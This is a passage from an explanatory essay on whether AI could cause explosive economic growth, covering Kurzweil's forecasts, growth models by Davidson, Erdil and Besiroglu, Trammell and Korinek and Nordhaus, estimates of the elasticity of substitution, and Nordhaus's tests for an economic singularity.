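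Some evidence could come sooner. Firms that spend heavily on retraining and redesign should pull ahead of those that only buy AI subscriptions, and the industries that reorganise most should accelerate first. The view would be weakened if they did not, or if productivity growth fell back as soon as hiring recovered or data centre construction slowed.

It is harder to distinguish a delay from a permanent weak link. In their April 2026 draft, Bontadini and colleagues treat redesigned processes and trained staff as organisational capital, which firms must build before they can benefit from AI. Their estimates of how firms respond to cheaper inputs are consistent with both a shortage of this capital so far and weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe. Growth should rise as firms build organisational capital if the shortage is the obstacle, but if the obstacle is tasks that AI cannot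 do, those tasks will still limit output after every firm has reorganised.

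## The view that growth will jump once machines replace labour

If tasks that only people can do are holding output back, growth could change abruptly once machines can do them too. On this view, cheap computing has so far only given workers better tools, and the supply of workers still limits what an economy can produce. A machine that could do any job would add to that supply, and an economy could use part of its output each year to build more of them. Kurzweil made the best-known popular forecast of this kind. Economists have since developed a more careful version, in which growth can stay ordinary until machines can replace people almost completely.

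### Kurzweil's forecast

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology speeds up its own progress. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and each success attracts more money for the next. The percentage growth rate therefore keeps rising, which makes progress faster than exponential. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

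He thought that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and that the economy's growth rate would double about as often. The American economy could therefore safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, the limit he said policymakers had set. Recessions would be shallow and short. Share prices should triple once investors understood this, which would add $40 trillion to their wealth.

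Kurzweil argued that growth had looked ordinary because the early part of an exponential curve looks flat. Few people noticed when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years during the 1980s, but many more did a decade later, when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time. He believed that the economy had just reached the stage where exponential growth becomes noticeable. Labour productivity had grown by 1.6 percent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 percent a year after that, and he said the official figures left out much of the improvement in quality.

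This explains how a rising level can go unnoticed, but not why the growth rate stayed the same. The internet quadrupled in both periods, so anyone tracking its percentage growth would have seen no change. Kurzweil's claim about the economy also doesn't fit the past. American income per person grew by about 2 percent a year from 1900 to 2000. If growth had doubled every decade to reach 3.5 percent in 2000, it would have been about 0.1 percent in 1950 and almost zero in 1900.

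### How the predictions turned out

According to FAI, American growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years between 2002 and 2024. One was 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and the other was 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s happened between those two years.

Kurzweil was more cautious about growth in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. FAI notes that he only repeated the World Bank's forecasts for the world economy, which were high because China and India were catching up. His boldest forecast was about computing. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a list of the book's predictions, he expected the singularity in the mid-2040s because the computing capacity built each year would by then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

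Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, calculated what the book implied for incomes. If productivity growth doubled every decade, it would rise from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the next decade and 14 percent in the one after. Average income would rise from $35,000 to more than $250,000 by 2025, a sevenfold increase. FAI puts real GDP per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 at the start of 2026, a rise of less than 60 percent. The real rise was probably smaller, because the first figure appears to be in 2005 prices and the second in more recent ones.

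Kurzweil also predicted in the mid-2000s that information technology would make up most of the economy by 2020. Its share of income in American private business is about 3 percent, or several percentage points higher if software is included.

In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil acknowledged that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and attributed much of this to digital products whose value goes uncounted. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that he expects indoor farming to make food much cheaper by the late 2020s and 3-D printing to end housing shortages. According to a Cato Institute review, he cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that existing technology could automate tasks that take up 63 percent of working time in rich countries. He thinks half of this could happen by 2030, while McKinsey expected it to take until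 2045.

Kurzweil's forecasts for computers came closer. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, by about 2023. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a leading AI chip of that year that cost about $30,000 and did about 4 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 1/150 of the computing power he expected, but if the amount doubled every year, he would be only about seven years late. The weak step in his argument is from cheaper computing to higher income, which his essay does not model.

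Some technology executives still expect a similar jump. FAI quotes Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about mid-2027. In the third quarter of 2026, American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent.

### Machines as workers

Economists start by distinguishing labour from other inputs, because an economy that produces more can build more machines and pay for more research, but does not automatically get more workers. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. A haulage firm can spend its profits on more lorries, but it also needs more drivers unless the lorries drive themselves.

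Suppose an economy doubles its machines and its research effort but not its workforce. With a capital share of 38 percent, twice as many machines raise output by about 30 percent. Twice as much research eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent, according to an estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom and his co-authors. Together, they raise output by 62 percent. This is not enough to pay for another doubling at the same pace, so growth fades unless the workforce also grows.

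If machines can do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Better technology raises output further, to about two and a half times its old level. Each doubling of inputs therefore yields more than enough output to double them again, so growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

Erdil and Besiroglu, like Davidson, define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. They calculate that this could happen even without new technology if mechanical workers were cheap enough. If a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, far fewer than Kurzweil assumed, hardware to match it cost about $15,000 in 2023. The economy could then grow by 30 percent a year if it invested about 20 percent of its output, a normal rate for a rich country.

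The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a brain did ten times as many calculations, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Even with the lower estimate of the brain's calculations, it would have to invest about 40 percent of output if equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. But Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to keep falling, halving about every two and a half years.

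Growth could look ordinary until machines that can replace labour became cheaper than workers. According to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a firm will build a robot that does a worker's job when the worker's wage is more than the robot's price would earn if spent on ordinary equipment. If capital receives 38 percent of income, this happens when a robot costs less than about 1.6 times the economy's capital per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, give $424,000 per worker. A robot that could do any job would therefore be worth building at any price below about $690,000, if it lasted as long as other equipment.

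If the robot cost twice as much, firms would not build any at first. But if capital per worker and wages grew by 2 percent a year, it would become worth building after 35 years, even if its price and abilities never changed. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build machines that do all work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable.

Incomplete automation could still cause a large one-off rise in output. If machines did nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a tenfold gain. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold gain because they also assume that all the economy's other resources move into the remaining tenth. They concede that the computers of 2023 were far from sufficient for this, since all of them together could have run at most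 about 100 million simulated workers.

### Ten thousand years of accelerating growth

Growth has been steady for about 150 years, but over thousands of years it has sped up. In the estimates Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years, and the second took about 500. A curve that David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted to these figures reaches infinity in 2047. A version of his model that allows for chance puts the first year of explosive growth at around 2043, with an 80 percent probability that it falls between 2034 and 2065.

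The usual explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas. When food was scarce, a better farming method let more people survive. A larger population produced more ideas, including better ways to farm. In a 1993 article, Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. If population and technology were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 120. But other factors could explain the match. Eurasia, for example, also had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did.

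The trend's main weakness as a forecast is that it has already broken down, since growth did not keep accelerating through the twentieth century. Davidson explains that from about 1880 people in rich countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so higher output no longer produced more people. AI workers would restore the feedback loop, because higher output would pay for more of them.

This account is plausible, but it means the long trend cannot predict an acceleration by itself. The forecast depends on machines that can replace people, and Roodman's dates do not show when those will exist. The ancient figures are also very uncertain. Many economists think growth rose in a single step around the Industrial Revolution, when it increased faster than Roodman's model would have predicted.

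### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus shows how growth could explode even without a sudden change in what machines can do. His 2015 model has two inputs. One is information capital, which keeps improving, and the other is labour, which here includes all other inputs:

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *L*)

*Y* is output, *K* is the amount of information capital, *A* is its quality and *L* is labour. Quality rises at a constant rate *h*, and the economy invests a fixed fraction of its output in new capital. If α is capital's share of income, then:

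growth of *Y* = α × (*h* + growth of *K*) + (1 − α) × growth of *L*

Because *h* is constant, the long-run result depends on what happens to α. With a constant elasticity of substitution, α follows this rule:

growth of α/(1 − α) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × growth of *AK*/*L*

If σ is below one, information capital's share of income falls towards zero as that capital becomes plentiful. Output then grows only as fast as labour, so growth per person fades to zero. Better computers would eventually make no difference to growth, but a real economy could still grow through other kinds of progress, which the model leaves out.

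If σ is exactly one, α stays constant. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, which gives:

growth of *Y* = growth of *L* + α*h*/(1 − α)

With an α of 3 percent and quality rising by 10 percent a year, information capital adds a steady 0.3 percentage points to annual growth per person.

If σ is above one, α rises towards one, so labour hardly matters and output becomes proportional to *AK*. The economy then consists of machines that build machines, and each generation is better at it. Suppose that reinvestment expands the stock of machines by 10 percent a year and their quality also rises by 10 percent a year. Output then grows by 20 percent a year. After seven years, each machine produces twice as much, so the same rate of investment expands the stock by 20 percent a year and output grows by 30 percent. Output growth reaches 50 percent a year after 14 years and 90 percent after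 21 years.

Nordhaus simulated this case with constant labour, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and a σ of 1.25. Growth explodes after about 70 years, although the pace of innovation stays constant.

Wages rise too, and by year 80 they are growing by 200 percent a year. Workers receive a shrinking share of income, but income grows so fast that their pay still rises. In this model, each 1 percent rise in output per worker raises wages by 1/σ percent, or 0.8 percent when σ is 1.25. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, σ would be infinite and wages would not rise.

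Other models are less favourable to workers. Trammell and Korinek show that wages can fall if firms stop investing in equipment for people and buy robots instead. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over all work within 20 years. Wages collapse shortly before full automation, and the economy then grows by 18 percent a year.

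Nordhaus also considers a σ above one between consumer products. He calls the resulting rise in growth "cost euphoria", the opposite of Baumol's cost disease. The effect is slow when the improving sector is small. In his example, computers start with 2 percent of spending and get 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods. With a σ of 1.25, their share reaches 2.6 percent after a decade, and total growth rises from 1.20 to 1.26 percent a year. At that pace, computers would need about 155 years to reach half of all spending. Growth would level off at the rate of the fastest sector, because the model does not include reinvestment of the extra output.

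In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that this is far from the only possible model of a singularity, though he considers it a good standard for later ones. The choice of model affects how much warning there would be. Nordhaus keeps σ above one from the start, so capital's share rises for decades before growth explodes. If σ is below one today and rises only when machines learn to do the remaining jobs, the warning signs might appear much later.

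### What could prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss nine reasons why AI that could replace most workers might still not cause explosive growth. They judge how likely each one is to prevent it:

| Objection | Their reply | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains would be too large for every country to give up | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Energy use could rise about a thousandfold | Unlikely |
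| Automation will take many decades | Automating the last tasks would release a rush of growth | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to use widely | Output could rise greatly even if people kept some tasks | Unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Statisticians would adapt | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | More mechanical workers raise output without new ideas | Very unlikely |
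| People will prefer services from other people | Output would still rise at least eightfold | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit growth | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Some of these replies show that output could become very large but not that it would grow very fast. The eightfold figure assumes that people keep a quarter of all tasks and that σ is one third. An eightfold rise counts as explosive growth only if it happens within eight years. Over 30 years, it is about 7 percent a year.

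Shortages may also slow growth more than the table suggests. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that physical capital will become the new bottleneck once human thinking is no longer essential. Trammell and Korinek consider natural resources, which now receive less than 5 percent of income. If land always received 5 percent, then even with full automation, growth would not accelerate without limit but would settle at 20 times the rate of TFP growth, or 20 percent a year if TFP grew by 1 percent.

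Newer work concentrates on automating research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research fields in which progress in one aids the others. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output goes to infinity within six years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the model, adds that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough to make growth explosive. One reason to doubt that threshold is that, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines have taken over nearly half of all tasks in American business since 1950 without speeding up growth.

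Such models also assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for the enormous numbers of researchers AI could supply. Many research steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so researchers cannot do them all at once.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. Davidson put the chance at more than one in three if such AI arrives, and at more than 10 percent overall. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow as population growth declined. Economists in a survey he cites were much more sceptical. All of them saw a 90 percent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100, but the survey did not ask them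 to consider advanced AI.

### AI in 2026 and the record of earlier forecasts

AI can now do intellectual work that very few people can. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was proved with AI in November 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising an AI model. Progress in robotics has been slower, and people still do most physical work.

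American productivity growth is still within its normal range. People who expect growth to jump argue that it has been steady because every earlier technology, from electricity to the internet, still needed people to work with it, so the steady trend is weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do everything. Davidson adds that a forecaster who ruled out growth rates above the historical range would have been wrong about both 1400 and 1900.

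Sceptics reply that people have often expected automation to transform the economy. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that people might be eight times better off in a hundred years and would then struggle to fill their free time. Nordhaus comments that there is no sign of too much leisure. But an eightfold rise in a century is only 2.1 percent a year, so Keynes correctly expected ordinary growth, though he wrongly thought people would use the gains to work much less.

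Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person could do "in our time". Yet he expected productivity to keep rising without speeding up much. Nordhaus thinks these two beliefs conflict, because computers that could do everything would greatly accelerate productivity. Simon was right about productivity, but computers could not do everything in his lifetime, so his forecast does not show what would happen if they could. Kurzweil's forecast failed more clearly, because he expected growth to accelerate long before machines could replace people.

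## Can computers replace what stays scarce? The evidence on substitution

The same fall in the cost of computing can have little effect on the economy or transform it, depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ). Suppose that computers account for 3 percent of income, roughly their share in American business, and get cheaper relative to everything else at a logarithmic rate of 20 percent a year. If σ is 0.9, their share of income falls by about 2 percent a year and they add less and less to growth. Their share rises if σ is 1.1 or 1.6, but it takes about 170 years to reach half of all income in the first case and 29 years in the second.

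Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) thousands of times, mostly between labour and capital as a whole. Few studies separate computers and software from other capital, and hardly any cover AI.

### Capital and labour

Economists estimate σ by comparing places, industries or periods in which wages differ relative to the cost of machines. Suppose machines cost the same in two cities, but wages are 10 percent higher in one. If firms in the high-wage city use 4 percent more capital per worker, σ is 0.4.

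σ is hard to estimate because new technology also changes how many machines firms use. If wages and capital per worker both rise by 10 percent over a decade, σ may be 1, or it may be 0.5, with better machines responsible for half of the increase in capital per worker. In 1978 Peter Diamond and his co-authors proved that data on output, inputs and prices over time cannot separate these explanations, so economists need wage differences unrelated to technology.

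Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, looked for such differences between local labour markets in the United States. A pleasant climate, for example, attracts workers and so affects local wages, but it has little to do with how factories use machines. Using census data on manufacturers, they estimated a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 at the level of the individual factory.

Their estimate for manufacturing as a whole is higher, at 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, factories that rely on machines can undercut those that rely on workers, so production moves towards them. In the simplest version of the model:

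σ for the sector = (1 − χ) × σ within factories + χ × ε

Here χ measures how much factories differ in their reliance on machines, and ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices. If χ is 0.1, σ within factories is 0.4, and ε is 3, then σ for the sector is 0.66. In the actual data, this shift between factories accounts for about a third of all substitution.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2021). The average was 0.9, but the least precise estimates tended to be the highest. Imprecise estimates should be too high as often as too low, so this suggests that researchers published large positive results and left out small or negative ones. Correcting for this bias reduced the average to 0.5.

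Gechert and his co-authors then gave more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries, and to those that use the return on capital as well as wages, which lowered the estimate to 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6 at 95 percent confidence. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective, so the evidence for a value below one is stronger than the evidence for 0.3 in particular. In a 2025 study cited by Jones and Tonetti, Young estimates σ at about 0.4 to 0.5 in American industries.

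The best-known estimate of σ above one is the 1.25 that Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman got in 2014 by comparing changes in the price of capital across countries. They were trying to explain why workers' share of income had fallen in many countries. Machines had become cheaper, which reduces workers' share only if σ is above one. According to Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, Glover and Short used similar data and got an estimate below one. They argued that Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate could be too high because it left out other influences.

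The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A country can substitute in ways that a factory cannot, for example by moving production between firms and industries. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that even if no individual producer can substitute, the economy as a whole can behave as if σ were 1. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, concludes that national estimates are a poor guide to how easily AI can replace workers in a particular firm or industry.

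### Computers, software and AI

Capital includes office buildings and lorries as well as computers, so a single σ can hide large differences. In their April 2026 draft, Bontadini and colleagues estimate separate values for nine industries in 11 European countries and the United States. Jerbashian does so for nine European countries between 1996 and 2020. The Bontadini draft shares its title, *Is Software Eating the World?*, with a 2024 paper by Aum and Shin. Aum and Shin use data on Korean firms, which record the software they buy as a separate asset.

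| Inputs compared | Data | σ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital and labour | Europe and the US | 0.54 | Bontadini and colleagues |
| Computers, software and communication equipment, and all other inputs | Europe and the US | 0.82 | Bontadini and colleagues |
| Software and all other inputs | Europe and the US | 0.39 | Bontadini and colleagues |
| Traditional capital and labour | Europe | 0.75 | Jerbashian |
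| Digital and intellectual property capital, and labour | Europe | 1.19 | Jerbashian |
| Equipment and labour | Korea | 0.6 | Aum and Shin |
| Software and labour | Korea | 1.6 | Aum and Shin |

Aum and Shin believe their results explain the old disagreement, because they find that ordinary equipment needs workers to operate it, whereas software replaces them. They attribute two-thirds of the fall in Korean workers' share of income between 1990 and 2018 to software, but only half of that effect came from firms replacing labour. The rest came from higher profit margins.

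The European results are harder to reconcile, because Bontadini and Jerbashian both use the EU KLEMS database. Jerbashian's digital category also includes research and organisational capital, and he compares it with labour alone. Bontadini and his co-authors compare software with every other input and leave out the software industry. The methods differ too. Jerbashian estimates the production function together with firms' responses to prices, an approach that has compared well with simpler methods in simulations.

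Even so, his results depend on how he groups the inputs. When he treats capital as a single input, σ is below one, but his separate estimates for each kind of capital imply an overall value of about 1.4. His estimate for digital capital and labour in the United States, 1.71, is based on only 24 yearly observations.

Price statistics can also make σ look too low if they understate how fast computers are getting cheaper. In the data that Bontadini and colleagues use, the cost of using information technology fell by only 0.6 percent a year in 2011–19. Suppose that computers' share of income falls by 2 percent a year and the official figures show their relative price falling by 4 percent. This implies a σ of 0.5, but if the price really fell by 20 percent, σ is 0.9. Understating the fall in price cannot make a σ above one look like one below one. Misclassified spending, such as cloud computing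 recorded as a running cost, could do that.

Kehrig (2018) found preliminary evidence that computers replace labour much more easily in some occupations than in others. *Hardware and software* (2024) suggests that this is because production needs both physical action and instructions. Software can replace human thinking, and machines can replace human muscle, but thinking cannot replace physical action. On this view, software could have a high σ with office workers while the economy as a whole still ran short of manual labour and machines.

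The most direct evidence on AI comes from the companies that develop it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In AI research, people think of ideas and use computing power to test them. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58.

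But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest models, which have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu count how many such experiments a company could run, instead of measuring its raw computing power, their estimate of σ falls to about zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

If σ is 2.58, AI researchers might be able to improve AI rapidly without more chips. But if it is near zero, progress would stall unless each improvement in algorithms made the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because both come from just 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. That assumption fixes the number of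 large experiments, so the estimate near zero is especially doubtful.

### Giving machines new tasks

The σ of 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model refers to substitution between tasks, such as designing a phone and selling it. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour are broader, because they also include the effect of machines taking over tasks from people.

Suppose a firm spends $40 on machines and $60 on workers, σ between tasks is 0.3, and wages rise by 10 percent. If the firm cannot automate anything new, it can only do a little more of the tasks that machines already do, so its ratio of machines to workers rises by about 3 percent. But the higher wage may make machines cheaper than workers for a few more tasks. If the firm automates $1 worth of work, it spends $41 on machines and $59 on workers, which raises the ratio by another 4 percent. An economist would see the ratio rise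 by 7 percent in total and estimate a σ of 0.7. If the firm automated $2 worth of work, the estimate would be about 1.2, even though σ between tasks was still 0.3.

An estimate above one therefore does not disprove the weak-link view. Jones and Tonetti treat the published estimates for capital and labour as an upper limit on σ between tasks, so they chose a value at the low end. Oberfield and Raval conclude that if firms can also change their technology when wages rise, σ for manufacturing lies between their main estimate and one.

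The upper limit holds only if people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. Bontadini and colleagues give the example of a dance video in which human dancers perform in front of a computer-generated backdrop. When people and machines have to work together like this, an estimate mixes substitution within tasks with substitution between them, so substitution between tasks could be easier than the estimate suggests.

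Jones and Tonetti cite computers' falling share of income in support of a low σ, but the σ it implies also depends on whether computers were taking over new tasks. If the set of tasks was fixed and the cost of using computers fell by 20 percent a year relative to other prices, a σ of 0.3 would have cut their share by about 14 percent a year. The share actually fell by about 1.4 percent a year, which under the same assumptions implies a σ of about 0.94. A σ of 0.3 fits only if computers were taking over new tasks quickly enough to offset most of the decline.

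### Whether past estimates apply to AI

Apart from Whitfill and Wu's, these estimates mostly describe machines that predate today's AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing countries, makes the same point about the wider literature. Its model assumes a σ of one between traditional capital and the combination of AI and workers, and treats σ between AI and workers as a separate parameter.

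Coey argues that information from the past three to five years should change economists' views, and that a model fitted to more than 40 years of data cannot reflect it. AI may alter relationships that the model treats as fixed. For example, it could make new ideas easier to discover by finding and combining earlier work. Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a kind of labour that firms can expand through investment.

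Adding digital workers would not by itself change the result. Jones and Tonetti's machines can already do any task at which they are cheaper than people, so the result depends on which tasks the digital workers can do. Coey also makes a stronger proposal, which is to let better machines improve people's productivity at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this effect out. If a nurse with an AI assistant could care for twice as many patients, the weak link would limit growth less, even though no machine had replaced the nurse. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

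The blogger who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 objects more directly that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the main constraint on output. On this account, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when single-purpose systems gave way to systems that apply what they learn to many tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030, after which energy shortages would limit growth more than labour shortages.

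The history of computing supports the more cautious view. Computers were general-purpose machines too, yet the economy still needed people for work that computers could not do. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

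Both sides accept that growth would accelerate sharply if machines could do everything, even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is low. They disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks that still require humans, and estimates from past decades cannot settle that.

Robots are the clearest test. If they can rewire old buildings or care for patients at night by the early 2030s, without a person beside them and for less than a worker's wage, the old estimates will be a poor guide. Demonstrating the ability would not be enough, because the model also depends on cost.

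Income shares could provide evidence sooner. If AI's share of income rises while its price keeps falling, firms must be substituting strongly towards it or giving it new tasks. The rise would have to last for years and extend beyond the AI industry, since a temporary shortage, like that of memory chips in 2026, can also raise spending. Bontadini and colleagues find that software's share of American business income has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly within the software industry. Elsewhere it has risen only modestly, though somewhat more if cloud computing payments count as capital.

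## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

Estimates of σ disagree, so another approach is to look for the effects that a high σ would have. If firms and households keep switching to information technology as it gets cheaper, several published statistics should change in predictable ways well before growth explodes. Nordhaus listed seven such changes in a 2015 working paper and looked for each one in American data. He defined the singularity as the point when the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. In his simulation of explosive growth, the economy passes that rate when capital receives about 80 percent of all income.

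### The seven tests of 2015

One test is whether households shift their spending towards cheaper goods, which Nordhaus calls cost euphoria. He used official data on up to 90 categories of consumption since 1929, from housing to food eaten on farms. For each period, he compared the change in each category's relative price with the change in its share of spending.

Across all periods, a category whose relative price fell by 10 percent lost about 2 percent of its share of spending, which implies a σ of about 0.8. In the most recent period, 1990–2013, categories that became relatively cheaper tended to gain share, with a σ of about 1.2, but a result that large could easily be due to chance. Information technology showed no clear pattern either. Computing equipment became about 21 percent cheaper each year between 1990 and 2012, and its share rose by almost 5 percent a year. Video and photographic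 equipment also became cheaper but lost share.

Shifts in spending had a tiny effect on total growth. In 12 industries with reliable price data, which made up about a third of GDP, they lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, because spending was not moving towards the fastest-improving goods. Most of the reduction came from petrol, which drivers keep buying when the price rises. Without petrol, the reduction was 0.015 points.

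The other six tests concern production. The most obvious is whether productivity growth is speeding up. TFP in American private business grew an average of 1.3 percent a year between 1949 and 2014, and the growth rate trended slightly downward. Nordhaus considered accelerating productivity a necessary sign but not a very informative one, because productivity can accelerate for reasons unrelated to computers.

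Three more tests concern wages and capital as a whole. In Nordhaus's model, wages rise faster and faster as output per worker grows. Capital goods should also become cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate, as computers and software replace equipment that improves more slowly. The capital–output ratio, which is the amount of quality-adjusted capital used per unit of output, should rise quickly.

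| Change per year | 1960–90 | 1990–2000 | 2000–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pay in private business | +2.3% | +2.6% | +1.5% (to 2013) |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | −1.4% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| Capital–output ratio | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |

All three results were negative. Pay growth slowed after 2000, the prices of capital goods fell more slowly, and the capital–output ratio declined slightly. The stock of computers grew 21 percent a year faster than output in the 1990s, but it was too small to raise the overall ratio. The difference shrank to 6 percent a year in 2000–12.

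The two tests with positive results measured shares. Capital's share of American income, measured as the part that did not go to employees, had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. Nordhaus extended that trend in a straight line and found that capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. His summary table rounds the time until then to 100 years.

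Information capital had also become a larger part of all privately owned capital, including houses:

| Share of private capital | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and other information equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Software, research and other intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Total | 4.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

Nordhaus projected the growth rate for 1960–2012 forward and concluded that information capital would not reach 80 percent within a century. If the total in the table kept growing at its 1960–2012 rate of 1.5 percent a year, it would reach 80 percent in about 2150. But most of the increase happened before 1990, and at the pace of 1990–2012 it would take more than 400 years.

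These two tests compare amounts of money at current prices, so they hardly depend on whether statisticians have measured the quality of computers correctly. Someone who thinks the official figures miss a productivity boom can therefore dismiss these two tests less easily than the productivity and wage tests.

### What changed in the later versions

The article appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. Nordhaus had already changed the tests in a January 2017 draft to the six that Stanford researchers attribute to the published article. He moved the figures on capital prices and wages to an appendix and treated consumer spending separately, because a shift in spending can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry.

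He added two tests. One looks for hidden productivity gains in industries outside information technology, which he did not find. The other looks directly at whether σ between capital and labour is above one. Using official data for American business, Nordhaus got different answers depending on what he assumed about technology:

| Estimated σ between capital and labour | 1948–2014 | 1948–65 | 1965–2014 |
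|---|---|---|---|
| Technology favours neither capital nor labour | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| Technology may steadily favour one of them | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The data cannot show which assumption is right. Diamond and his co-authors identified the same problem in 1978. Nordhaus called the result ambiguous and wrote that "the data speak softly if at all."

He also roughly estimated σ for information capital by comparing changes in each asset's price with changes in its share of the capital stock. The estimate for information equipment over 1929–2015 was about 1.6. For 2000–15, it was 0.6 for computers but 1.25 for software. The method attributes every change in share to price, so if firms find new uses for software, the estimate of σ is too high.

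The draft also extended some of the data. Its productivity series goes back to 1890 and shows growth rising until the 1950s and slowing after 1970. The capital share data run to 2015 instead of 2013. Four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous, and the same two as before were positive, with the same dates.

In the opening pages of the published article, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, Nordhaus again concludes that the singularity is not near. He calls this conclusion tentative and adds that the tests can give early warning if the situation changes.

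### The Stanford tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) began publishing a regularly updated successor to these tests, first called the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed the Transformation Tracker. The lab is looking for a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

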